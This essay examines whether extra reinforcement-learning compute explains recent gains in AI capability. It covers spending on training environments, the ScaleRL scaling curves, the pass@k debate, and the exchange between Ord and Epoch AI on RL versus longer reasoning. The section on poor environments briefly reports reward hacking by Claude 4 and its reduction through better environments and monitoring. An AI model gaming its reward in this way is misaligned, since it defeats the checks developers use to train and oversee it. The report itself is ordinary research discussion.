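Some of the growth is also existing spending that moved between vendors. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, and several competing developers mostly stopped using Scale because they did not want Meta to learn what data they were buying. Surge, Mercor and others took over the work. Judging by Mercor's sales alone would therefore overestimate how fast total spending grew.

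The Chinese market appears to be much smaller. In *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* (September 2026), The Information put the company's orders at $30 million. But Chinese developers also buy abroad. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that RL environments played a large part in making Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 more capable, though they offer no test of this.

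Spending on bought tasks probably explains little of the initial jump in benchmark scores, although it may have helped to keep them rising afterwards. Foody says that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $3 billion in 27 months, which puts the $1 million figure in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1-preview. Most of the growth in the table came in 2026. The first reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics and code, where tasks were already plentiful, and mathematics problems don't need elaborate environments.

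### Work without an invoice

Vendors' sales don't include the environments that developers build themselves. Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told TechCrunch that all the big AI developers were building environments in-house and also looking to outside vendors. Using an in-house team avoids paying the vendor's margin and keeps training plans secret. The team may also know the subject better, particularly when the task is AI research. OpenAI is building its own team to manage human experts, and xAI has hired AI tutors since its early days. As more work moves in-house, vendors' sales could fall while total work on tasks keeps rising.

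Vendors can't say exactly how customers use their products, even with full access to their own contracts. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to determine how much of this use was for RL and how much was for producing example solutions for fine-tuning. Companies behind the frontier seem to produce more example solutions, because a large RL system is hard to build. Another seller estimated that customers ask for RL environments 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks, so most requests are at least meant for RL.

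Companies may pay nothing for user data. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can turn its users' work into training tasks. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it doesn't need to pay anyone to imitate them, and it can see how hundreds of millions of people use these products. Kourabi and Patel think internal politics has slowed Google's use of this data. If Google does train on it, this valuable input won't appear in any vendor's revenue. Partnerships can also provide inputs that vendor revenue doesn't include. Anthropic has worked with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI with the online-shopping company Shopify. Such partners probably help design tasks, though the terms are private.

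Some of the uncounted input is compute used to prepare task data. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions in one RL stage for its Qwen3 models, but Patel and Kourabi point out that every question had to be new to the model, help cover a broad range of subjects, and be as hard as possible without being beyond the model's ability. Finding such questions means generating many more and having models attempt them repeatedly, which takes compute before the RL stage begins.

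The timing of payments makes the accounts even harder to interpret. A developer pays for a copy of a website once and can use it for several generations of models. In the year of purchase, spending looks high relative to any improvement, and in later years the copy appears free.

### Did poor environments hold RL back?

In 2025 Greenblatt repeatedly heard people explain RL's results so far by saying that developers had multiplied RL compute but used it on poor environments, because they couldn't find enough good ones quickly. These people expected capabilities to jump well above the existing trend once developers had good environments.

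Many environments were poor. A researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that people use AI to throw together buggy copies of websites, and that a large number of environments are useless as a result. Better environments seem to help with at least some problems. Patel and Kourabi report that Anthropic greatly reduced reward hacking in Claude 4 by improving its environments, making rewards clearer and monitoring training, though it is hard to say how much each measure contributed.

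Greenblatt agrees that better environments would matter a lot, but he doubts they would cause a sudden jump. Developers had been improving their environments all along, and he thinks this produced a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so the trend already includes those gains. Progress would slow without a steady supply of advances, many of which look to people inside the companies as if they will break the trend.

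Greenblatt argues that putting more staff and money into environments would bring only a small net gain, because those resources would come from other projects that were nearly as useful. He is responding to the suggestion that developers had only just begun to take the quality of environments seriously, so most of the gains still lay ahead. He accepts that environments could be a far better use of resources than anything else, but he found little public evidence for it.

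A more ambitious version of the argument is that AI systems will soon build good environments themselves. Greenblatt expects them to help people build mediocre ones first, which would spread the gains over time. Snorkel's practice in September 2026 fits this fairly well. According to CNA, its experts still devised the scenarios, tasks and rubrics, while AI did much of the checking. Micro1 had gone further with some products, such as automatically generated video descriptions.

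Greenblatt also considers whether companies had been making mistakes in their largest training runs. He thinks they will always make some, because they keep moving to bigger clusters and newer methods. He estimates that even if fixing the mistakes were equivalent to having four times as much compute, the benefit would be only about half a year of normal progress.

His argument is persuasive as a warning against expecting a leap from every new advance, but it is hard to test because almost any smooth trend would fit it. Vendors' revenue growth is a partial check. Spending on tasks rose very quickly between late 2025 and autumn 2026 without an obvious jump in scores. In September 2026, Epoch AI still found the record score of reasoning models rising by about 14 points a year on the ECI.

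However, the ECI may be poorly suited to detecting one, because it leans towards mathematics and code. Office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, was among the main growth areas for new environments, and models could have improved sharply at it without much effect on their ECI scores. More expensive tasks may also have been needed just to keep the index rising at its old pace.

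If Greenblatt is right, better environments already account for some of the gains of 2024 and 2025, and counting RL compute would still leave out an important input. If poor environments were instead holding RL back, those gains understate what the same compute could have achieved with better tasks. Nobody on either side has measured the quality of the environments that leading developers used. A direct test would be to train the same model twice with equal RL compute, once on cheap tasks and once on expensive ones.

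## Controlled experiments: how performance responds to more RL compute

Researchers have mostly varied the amount of RL compute rather than the quality of tasks. They keep the model and tasks the same, train for longer, and record how performance changes. This avoids the main difficulty in comparing released models, in which RL compute, length of reasoning and much else grew together. Khatri and colleagues, mainly at Meta, published one of the largest of these studies in October 2025. They describe a training recipe called ScaleRL and give a formula for predicting how much a recipe will gain from more compute.

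### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they gave it 1,000 other problems from the same collection, with sixteen attempts at each, and recorded the pass rate. They fitted the results with this curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

- C is the RL compute used so far, in GPU-hours.
- R is the pass rate after that much compute.
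- R0 is the pass rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R0 to A.
- B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs around that midpoint.

Suppose R0 is 0.20, A is 0.61 and Cmid is 5,000 GPU-hours. The value of A, the ceiling, is Khatri and colleagues' estimate for ScaleRL, and the other two values are illustrative.

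| GPU-hours | Pass rate if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.237 | 0.204 |
| 5,000 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 50,000 | 0.573 | 0.606 |
| 500,000 | 0.606 | 0.610 |

If B is 1, going from 5,000 to 50,000 hours raises the pass rate by 0.168, and the next tenfold increase adds 0.033, a fifth as much. Khatri and colleagues fitted a B of about 2 for ScaleRL. At that value, the second tenfold increase adds about a fiftieth as much as the first.

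Going from 500 to 5,000 hours also adds 0.168 if B is 1. A developer that starts low on the curve can therefore multiply its compute by ten twice without seeing its gains shrink, then get very little from a third tenfold increase. OpenAI's tenfold increase from o1 to o3 could have brought a large or small gain, depending on where o1 was on the curve.

To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted the curve to the first 50,000. The curve's prediction closely matched the rest of the run. They did the same with Scout, a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family, and successfully predicted its results up to 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000.

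These tests cover only a twofold to threefold increase in compute. No run can confirm a ceiling that the model would reach only with unlimited compute, and estimates of that ceiling from three repeats of the same run had an error margin of about 0.02. The longest run took about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's training, on faster chips but with a much smaller model. This is a lot of compute for a published experiment, but probably little compared with what the leading developers were using by then.

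### Changes that raised the ceiling

Before the long training run, Khatri and colleagues tested changes to a baseline recipe that resembled DeepSeek's algorithm. Two of the changes considerably raised the estimated performance ceiling.

One change was to the loss function, the formula that turns scored attempts into weight updates. With the baseline's loss, DAPO, the model stops learning from a token once its probability has moved past a cap. CISPO, the alternative, uses the cap to limit how heavily the token counts, so the model still learns from it.

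The other was numerical precision. The processors that generate the attempts run different software from those that update the weights, and the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update divides one probability by the other, so even small mismatches can distort it. When Khatri and colleagues switched the model's final layer to more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

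Longer attempts and larger batches also raised the ceiling, but they slowed early progress, so a short trial would have favoured the wrong settings. Other choices, such as how to average over attempts of different lengths and how to rescale their scores, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. Letting processors keep generating attempts during weight updates saved a lot of compute by reducing idle time, but barely changed the ceiling.

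The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 depends partly on what else is in the recipe. After combining the best choices into ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues reversed them one at a time, and the ceiling hardly moved in most cases. The precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, though it still helped Scout. Going back to DAPO left the ceiling about the same and reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77. Some of the changes probably fix the same instability, so a recipe that already has one of them gains less from adding another.

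Even so, part of the apparent return to RL compute may come from a better recipe. Suppose a developer moves from a recipe with a ceiling of 0.52, trained for 5,000 GPU-hours, to one with a ceiling of 0.61, trained for 50,000. If the other values match the B = 1 example, the pass rate rises from 0.36 to 0.573, or about 21 percentage points. An outsider who knew only about the increase in compute would attribute the entire gain to it.

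With the old recipe, the extra compute would have added 13 points, leaving 8 for the better recipe. If the developer had changed the recipe first, the new recipe would have added only 4.5 points and the compute almost 17. The split depends on the order because the better recipe adds more points when the developer uses more compute, so neither split is more correct.

A ceiling can also make it impossible to express a better method as the multiple of compute that would bring the same improvement. On this curve, the old recipe cannot score above 0.52 with any amount of compute, so if the new recipe scores 0.55, no multiple of compute would match it.

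### Power laws, straight lines and S-curves

Other researchers have fitted different curves to RL. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 series on mathematics. They found a power law:

log L = −k · log C + E

Here L is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, C is compute, and k and E are constants for each model size. Each tenfold rise in compute reduces errors by the same proportion, and the only ceiling is a perfect score. Larger models had a higher k, so they learned more from the same compute, but this advantage levelled off above 32 billion parameters. Meta's curves for Muse Spark have a third shape, a straight line on which each tenfold rise in steps adds the same number of points.

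In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the straight line with the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues use. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, each for 200 steps, and both the line and the S-curve fitted the results almost perfectly. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The other copy levelled off as the S-curve predicts, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

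Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically that, in a simplified model of RL, both curves closely approximate the same process over a limited range, so a good fit is weak evidence for either curve.

The choice between a straight line and an S-curve matters much more for a tenfold rise in compute than for a twofold one. In the B = 1 example, a straight line through the values at 5,000 and 50,000 hours gives 0.62 at 100,000 hours, compared with 0.59 on the S-curve. At 500,000 hours, the line gives 0.74 and the S-curve 0.61. Khatri and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions at two to three times the compute they had used for fitting, whereas OpenAI and xAI described tenfold increases between consecutive models. Using either curve to predict the gain from a tenfold increase would therefore be risky.

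### Familiar problems, many times over

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME also rose with more compute, but AIME is mathematics too. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics brought steady gains on other mathematics tests, from school exercises to competition problems, but almost none on code or general science. The larger models got worse at a logic puzzle.

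The effects outside mathematics also depend on the model. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B the same mathematics training, and on many tests in other subjects one improved while the other declined. More RL on mathematics therefore won't reliably raise the parts of a broad capability measure, such as the ECI, that don't test mathematics. To improve a model in other subjects, a developer probably has to find or buy other kinds of tasks and train on those too.

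In these experiments, more RL compute also usually means training on the same problems again. Tan and colleagues measured the effect of this reuse by keeping the total amount of training fixed while shrinking the set of problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 times the model overfitted, doing well on the training problems at the expense of new ones.

The longest ScaleRL run may have gone well past that point. It had 7,400 steps, and Khatri and colleagues give its batch size as 2,048 problems, which would mean about 290 passes through the collection. But elsewhere they count batches in attempts, and if 2,048 is the number of attempts, at sixteen per problem, the run made only about 18 passes. They dropped problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time, so the harder ones came up more often. If the model did see its problems hundreds of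 times, a steady supply of new ones might have raised its performance ceiling.

### How to divide a compute budget

Within the RL stage, a developer must choose between more problems and more attempts per problem. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends more problems when the budget allows only a few training steps, and more attempts per problem as the number of steps grows. Khatri and colleagues varied the number of attempts from 8 to 32 while keeping the batch size fixed, and their curves hardly changed. They note that the choice could matter more with much larger batches.

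The developer also has to divide compute between writing attempts, updating weights and grading. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) tested different divisions of a fixed compute budget on small Qwen2.5 models. When a simple rule graded the attempts, training reward was highest with about 72% of the compute going to updates. When a second model graded the reasoning, the best share for updates fell to about 44%, partly because grading used some of the budget.

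But the best setting for each type of reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on two mathematics tests with 500 questions in all, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. The study is better evidence that the compute needed for grading affects how a budget should be divided than that any particular division is best.

How compute is divided between pre-training and RL matters more for returns. Shen and colleagues studied this division with small models that play chess. They pre-trained the models on records of human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles. The model got a reward only if it found every correct move. Because the models were small, Shen and colleagues could start RL from many points in pre-training and see which combination did best for a given total amount of compute.

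They summarise the results in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log C − log Cref)

R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, and C is the RL compute. Cref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, and f(L) is the result at that amount. L measures how badly the pre-trained model predicts moves in new human games, and R is higher when L is lower. The slope g depends on the number of parameters N and, more strongly, on the number of pre-training tokens T. A model with more pre-training therefore starts RL from a better position and gains more from each tenfold rise in RL compute. A 1-billion-parameter language model, tested on mathematics at 14 stages of pre-training, showed the same pattern.

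The simple equation in the first section gave pre-training and RL compute separate terms. If the chess results generalize, the effect of RL compute depends on how much pre-training came before it, so a developer that increases both will gain more than the equation predicts.

Shen and colleagues estimate that the best share of total compute to devote to RL rises with the budget, from about 20% where a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice to about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model is. R1-Zero's RL used perhaps 0.5% as many operations as pre-training. If shares of 20–28% were also right for large language models, developers in early 2025 were using far too little RL and could expect unusually good returns from adding more until they reached those shares. That may be part of what happened, but the largest chess budget was 10^21 FLOP, thousands of times less than DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

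In a theoretical study, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about large budgets. They calculate the best division of compute for a very simple network that goes through pre-training, fine-tuning and RL. Pre-training takes the largest share, while RL's share first rises with the budget and then falls. One possible reason is that Shen and colleagues kept the fine-tuning stage fixed, whereas Patel and colleagues let it grow, and in their model longer fine-tuning makes the later RL work better.

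Their model also shows why RL depends heavily on its starting point. In the main version, a learner makes six decisions in a row and gets a reward only if all six are right. If it gets each decision right half the time, it succeeds in 1.6% of attempts and has little to learn from. At 90% accuracy per decision, it succeeds in 53% of attempts. Fine-tuning gives feedback on every decision, so it gets the learner through the early period when rewards are rare. Patel and colleagues saw a similar effect in a 1-billion-parameter language model, whose reward stayed near zero at first under RL alone but rose sooner after some fine-tuning.

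The best division can also depend on how hard the target tasks are. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 steps, then divided a fixed budget between mid-training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 steps. On new problems of that length, a small amount of RL after a lot of mid-training gave the best single-attempt results. On problems with 15 to 20 steps, which none of the training had covered, the models did better when most of the budget went to RL.

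### New ability or better use of old ability

RL may teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only make the model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. They call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

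According to Zhang and colleagues, Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL mostly makes models more reliable. Their RL-trained models beat the base models when each had one attempt, but the advantage shrank with more attempts, and with enough attempts the base models could do better.

A model can improve at pass@1 while getting worse at pass@1024. For example, a base model might solve one problem in a two-problem benchmark 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Its pass@1 would be 15.5%, and its pass@1024 would be close to 100%, because it would almost certainly solve both problems with 1,024 attempts at each. RL might then raise the first success rate to 90% but reduce the second to zero, because the approach that occasionally solved the second problem rarely earned a reward in training. Pass@1 would rise to 45%, while pass@1024 would fall to 50%.

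ProRL, a 2025 project, provided evidence on the other side. Liu and colleagues trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model for unusually long. The run took about 16,000 GPU-hours and 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, according to Khatri and colleagues. Liu and colleagues reported that the model learned problem-solving methods that the base model lacked. On this view, earlier researchers may have missed new abilities because they stopped RL too soon or tested on subjects that pre-training already covered well.

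Later results suggest that each side is right about some tasks. Zhang and colleagues knew exactly what data their models were pre-trained on. On problems as hard as those in pre-training, RL improved pass@1 but not pass@128. On harder problems, it also improved pass@128, as long as the RL tasks were just beyond what the model could already do reliably. Some of these gains came on problems the base model almost never solved even with 128 attempts.

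RL's success still depended on pre-training. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues presented the same arithmetic in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, and varied how many simple examples of that setting the model saw in pre-training. When these examples made up 0.1% of the data or less, RL failed to carry the model's skills over to the new setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on the hardest problems.

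Cheng and colleagues tested larger models. In mathematics, RL most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a programming benchmark, RL on mathematics alone and RL on both mathematics and code changed pass@1024 in opposite directions.

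They also compared the methods the models used to solve 240 questions, with sixteen answers per question from each model. The RL-trained model used an average of 2.66 methods per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's sixteen answers to the same question. The base model may still use these methods sometimes, because sixteen answers is a small sample. If it uses a method 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that sixteen answers won't include it.

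How to interpret the chess study also depends on what counts as a new ability. Shen and colleagues found that on hard puzzles, RL often raised a correct move into the model's top three choices when the fine-tuned model had given it less than a 5% chance. RL also made some wrong moves on these puzzles more likely, and the share of puzzles that the larger models solved within sixteen attempts stayed nearly flat. Extra pre-training often raised that share more than the same compute spent on RL. The fine-tuned model could already produce a move it gave a 4% chance, so this evidence slightly favors the view that RL draws out existing ability over the view that it creates new ability.

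The difference may not matter much to someone using the model. A person who gets one answer per question benefits when the success rate rises from 1% to 60%, and most benchmarks record that improvement too. A base model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is right.

The returns to RL compute depend on whether RL mainly draws out ability a model gained in pre-training or can also build new skills. If it mainly draws out ability, some of the gains of 2024 and 2025 came from pre-training that developers had already paid for. RL compute would look extremely productive at first, because a small amount makes a large earlier investment more useful. Returns would then fall as less untapped ability remained, unless developers also pre-trained better models. If RL can also build new skills, it could keep bringing gains for longer without more pre-training,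 provided developers kept supplying harder tasks.

Despite the positive results, RL still depends on pre-training, and it failed when Zhang and colleagues' models had seen almost nothing of the new setting. The starting model also mattered in the ScaleRL experiments, where Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the RL compute. An analyst who counted only RL compute would conclude that Scout's training was at least six times as efficient, although both models used the same RL recipe.

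## Comparing released models: better training or longer thinking

Outsiders cannot run controlled experiments on the leading developers' models, so they compare released models. A reasoning model has usually been trained with more RL than its predecessor and also writes far more tokens before it answers. The usual measure of input leaves out both the RL compute and the extra tokens. If longer thinking produced most of the gain, counting RL compute alone will not explain the rise in returns.

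### How much pre-training would match a reasoning model

In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how many times more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o. They call this multiple the compute-equivalent gain.

To calculate it, they took a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-curve relating pre-training compute to the score on one benchmark. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute used to train the ordinary model.

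Suppose the curve passes through 50% at 10^25 FLOP and 75% at 10^26. If the ordinary model used 10^25 FLOP and its reasoning version scores 75%, the gain is a factor of 10. A score of 90% would make it 100, and 95% about 480. Because the curve flattens near the top, a difference of a few points between two strong models can mean a very large difference in equivalent compute.

Epoch AI estimated o1's gain over GPT-4o at about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Its estimates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain over the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 1 to 100 across three benchmarks and several thinking budgets, with a central value near 10. The Claude comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off as an "upgraded version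 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet", but an upgrade could include other changes.

Epoch AI treats the gain as mainly algorithmic because it assumes the reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute. Dividing the gain of 9 by 1.2 still leaves 7.5. The assumption is reasonable for o1, but it would be wrong for Grok 4 if xAI's chart is right. The division also treats RL compute as equivalent to pre-training compute and ignores the extra compute the models use to answer questions.

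Ho and Berg call several parts of their method suspicious. Later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve overstates the effect of compute and makes the gain from reasoning look too small. Benchmark questions may also have leaked into training data. The measured gain varies by benchmark as well. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the mathematics competition, as on GPQA Diamond.

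The result was hard to check on other model families. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models to fit a good curve, and DeepSeek had already distilled an early R1 model into V3, so V3 was not a clean starting point.

About 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and most of the others improved by more than five percentage points. Reasoning models gained little on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken, which broadly fits the idea that RL helps most where answers are easy to check. But o1 beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers, even though GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and probably used more training compute.

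### Splitting the gain for Claude

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with extended thinking on or off, using the same weights. Epoch AI therefore divided the gain with thinking by the gain without it, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. These contributions multiply, so a tenfold total gain would split into about 3.2-fold from each.

Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning thinking on multiplied the token count by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI's split therefore counts any gain from the longer answers with thinking off as better training.

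The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord corrected for this with the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He plotted each version's score against the logarithm of its output length. The versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay close to a straight line, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lay slightly below it. The vertical distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the line shows how much better the newer model does at the same output length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer outputs.

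| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so each tenfold increase in length added about 19 points. Training added 6 points, roughly as much as doubling the length would.

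The 92% for Mock AIME is the least reliable share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to zero there, and a straight line cannot continue for long near zero. Ord acknowledges this but says training still contributes much less than length if he fits an S-curve instead. He also points out that any other improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet would count as part of the gain at equal length, so the true effect of RL could be even smaller.

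A more basic limitation is that the percentages depend on whether one adds RL or longer answers first, just as the split between ScaleRL's better recipe and larger compute budget depends on their order. RL taught the model to make good use of long answers, and a model without that skill would gain little from writing more. If one lengthens the answers first and then adds RL, RL gets the credit for most of the improvement. Ord's 82% is therefore the share of the gain that would disappear if the newer model had to answer as briefly as the old one. Without RL, the model would probably have lost much more than the other 18% of the gain.

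### Two slopes on OpenAI's chart

Later that month Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, turned to what happens as developers keep adding RL. He used OpenAI's two o1 plots of AIME accuracy. His argument goes as follows:

1. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and each covers a range of about 100 times.
2. Over that range, more inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to about 80%.
3. Over the same range, more RL compute raises accuracy from about 33% to about 66%.
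4. The RL line is therefore about half as steep, so the same gain requires twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

The last figure depends somewhat on the shape of the curve. A straight line through Ord's two RL values rises by 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times the compute. Ord thinks the curve is probably S-shaped, with slower progress near the ends, which raises the multiple to about 11,000.

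If RL compute needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference compute for the same gain, then it has to rise by the square of the increase in inference compute. Ten times the RL compute should improve results about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer.

Ord checks this against later OpenAI models. The chart from o3's launch, which uses a different version of AIME, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold, which is close to the predicted rate. OpenAI's comparison of o1 and o3 at different answer lengths also fits, because o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3.

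He finds the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. This would support the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI has not published that figure, so the comparison is hardly an independent test. Both comparisons also reflect any other differences between the models. Epoch AI thought it very possible, for example, that o3 started from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. If a better base model produced part of the improvement, ten times the RL improved performance less than using three times the tokens would have.

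Ord then converts RL compute into an equivalent amount of pre-training compute. The jumps from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100 times more pre-training compute. He cites Jones (2021) and Epoch AI for the estimate that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If RL compute has to grow by the square of that factor, matching one GPT generation takes a millionfold increase. At that rate, ten times the RL compute has about the same effect as 2.2 times the pre-training compute.

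Scaling RL was still worthwhile at first because it used so little compute to begin with. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 raises total training compute by only 9% and gives OpenAI an improvement that would otherwise require tripling the tokens in every answer. Ord estimates that by October 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his conversion rate, they had gained the equivalent of a GPT generation from an input that barely shows up in the usual compute series.

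Oxford's online repository lists *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025) as a preprint without peer review, but the essay received detailed criticism elsewhere.

### Why the RL line might be less steep

Ord suggests that RL is inefficient because a model learns little from each attempt. A long attempt may yield only a pass or a fail, whereas pre-training gives feedback on every token. He puts the difference at more than ten thousandfold per FLOP.

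A reader commenting on the forum version of the essay *How well does RL scale* pointed out that a constant disadvantage cannot make the line less steep. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute, its line would sit further to the right on a logarithmic chart, but each tenfold increase in compute would still bring the same gain. The line gets flatter only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on.

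Longer attempts would have that effect. Ord replied that average length in DeepSeek's R1 work grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over roughly 8,000 training steps. (At those lengths, an average of 10,000 tokens per attempt is probably too high for R1-Zero, and its RL used even less than 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP.) If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, s, total compute C grows as s². A developer who uses 100 times the compute gets only ten times as many steps. If capability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, then

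log s = ½ log C

and the line is half as steep as it would be with attempts of constant length. Ord was unsure about the assumptions, but this is a simple explanation of at least part of what he observed.

The same reader thought that too little data might also flatten the line. RL compute was cheap to increase at first, so developers may have increased it faster than their supply of tasks, and the models may have overfitted. He guessed that with more tasks and better control of length, matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL, rather than a million times as much.

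Another reader objected that more RL lets a model reach scores that its predecessor could not reach with any amount of thinking. GPT-5 beats GPT-4 even when both have huge inference budgets. On tasks where this happens, no amount of inference can replace the added RL, just as no amount of compute takes a ScaleRL-type curve above its ceiling. Ord agreed that RL makes longer thinking more useful, and his main concern was that users then have to pay for that thinking every time they use the model.

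### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of this. It grants that if a model can solve a task at all by thinking longer, doing so is often more efficient than more RL, and that RL opens up new tasks largely by making long outputs productive.

The writer doubts the slope, however. The o1 plots have few points and no numbers on their compute axes, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders cannot see. Methods have also improved. ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of standard GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, although at far lower compute than o1 or o3. Ord's gap between the RL and inference slopes is a factor of two, so an improvement of that size would close it if the inference slope stayed the same. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL compute in 2024, when it was still a small part of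 the cost of training.

Controlled experiments give another reason not to rely on one slope. In Shen and colleagues' chess models, the RL line became steeper with more pre-training, and *IsoCompute Playbook* reports that RL scaling depends on how the base model and the set of problems interact. The o1 plot shows one company's recipe applied to one base model on one type of problem, so a developer with a better base model or a wider set of tasks might see a different slope.

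Epoch AI also argues that longer thinking won't stay expensive. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to match that score. Because its tokens cost more, the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in those eight months. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. It credits distillation, shorter reasoning, more efficient software and cheaper hardware. It also warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

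*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found about the same rate in a larger set of prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on Mock AIME (5.3 to 25.9). Meanwhile, the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

These falling prices are a good answer to Ord's worry about a lasting burden on users, but they do little to explain the record scores of 2024 and 2025, which came from models that were new and expensive at the time. Even if a later model can reach the same score cheaply, the first one used a lot of inference compute to get there.

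### Progress at a fixed price

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress came with higher spending on inference. They measured how fast benchmark scores rose over time among models for which no earlier model was both cheaper and better. Then they added the price of running the benchmark to the regression and looked at how much the trend slowed.

| Benchmark | Yearly trend | Yearly trend at a fixed price | Reduction |
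|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

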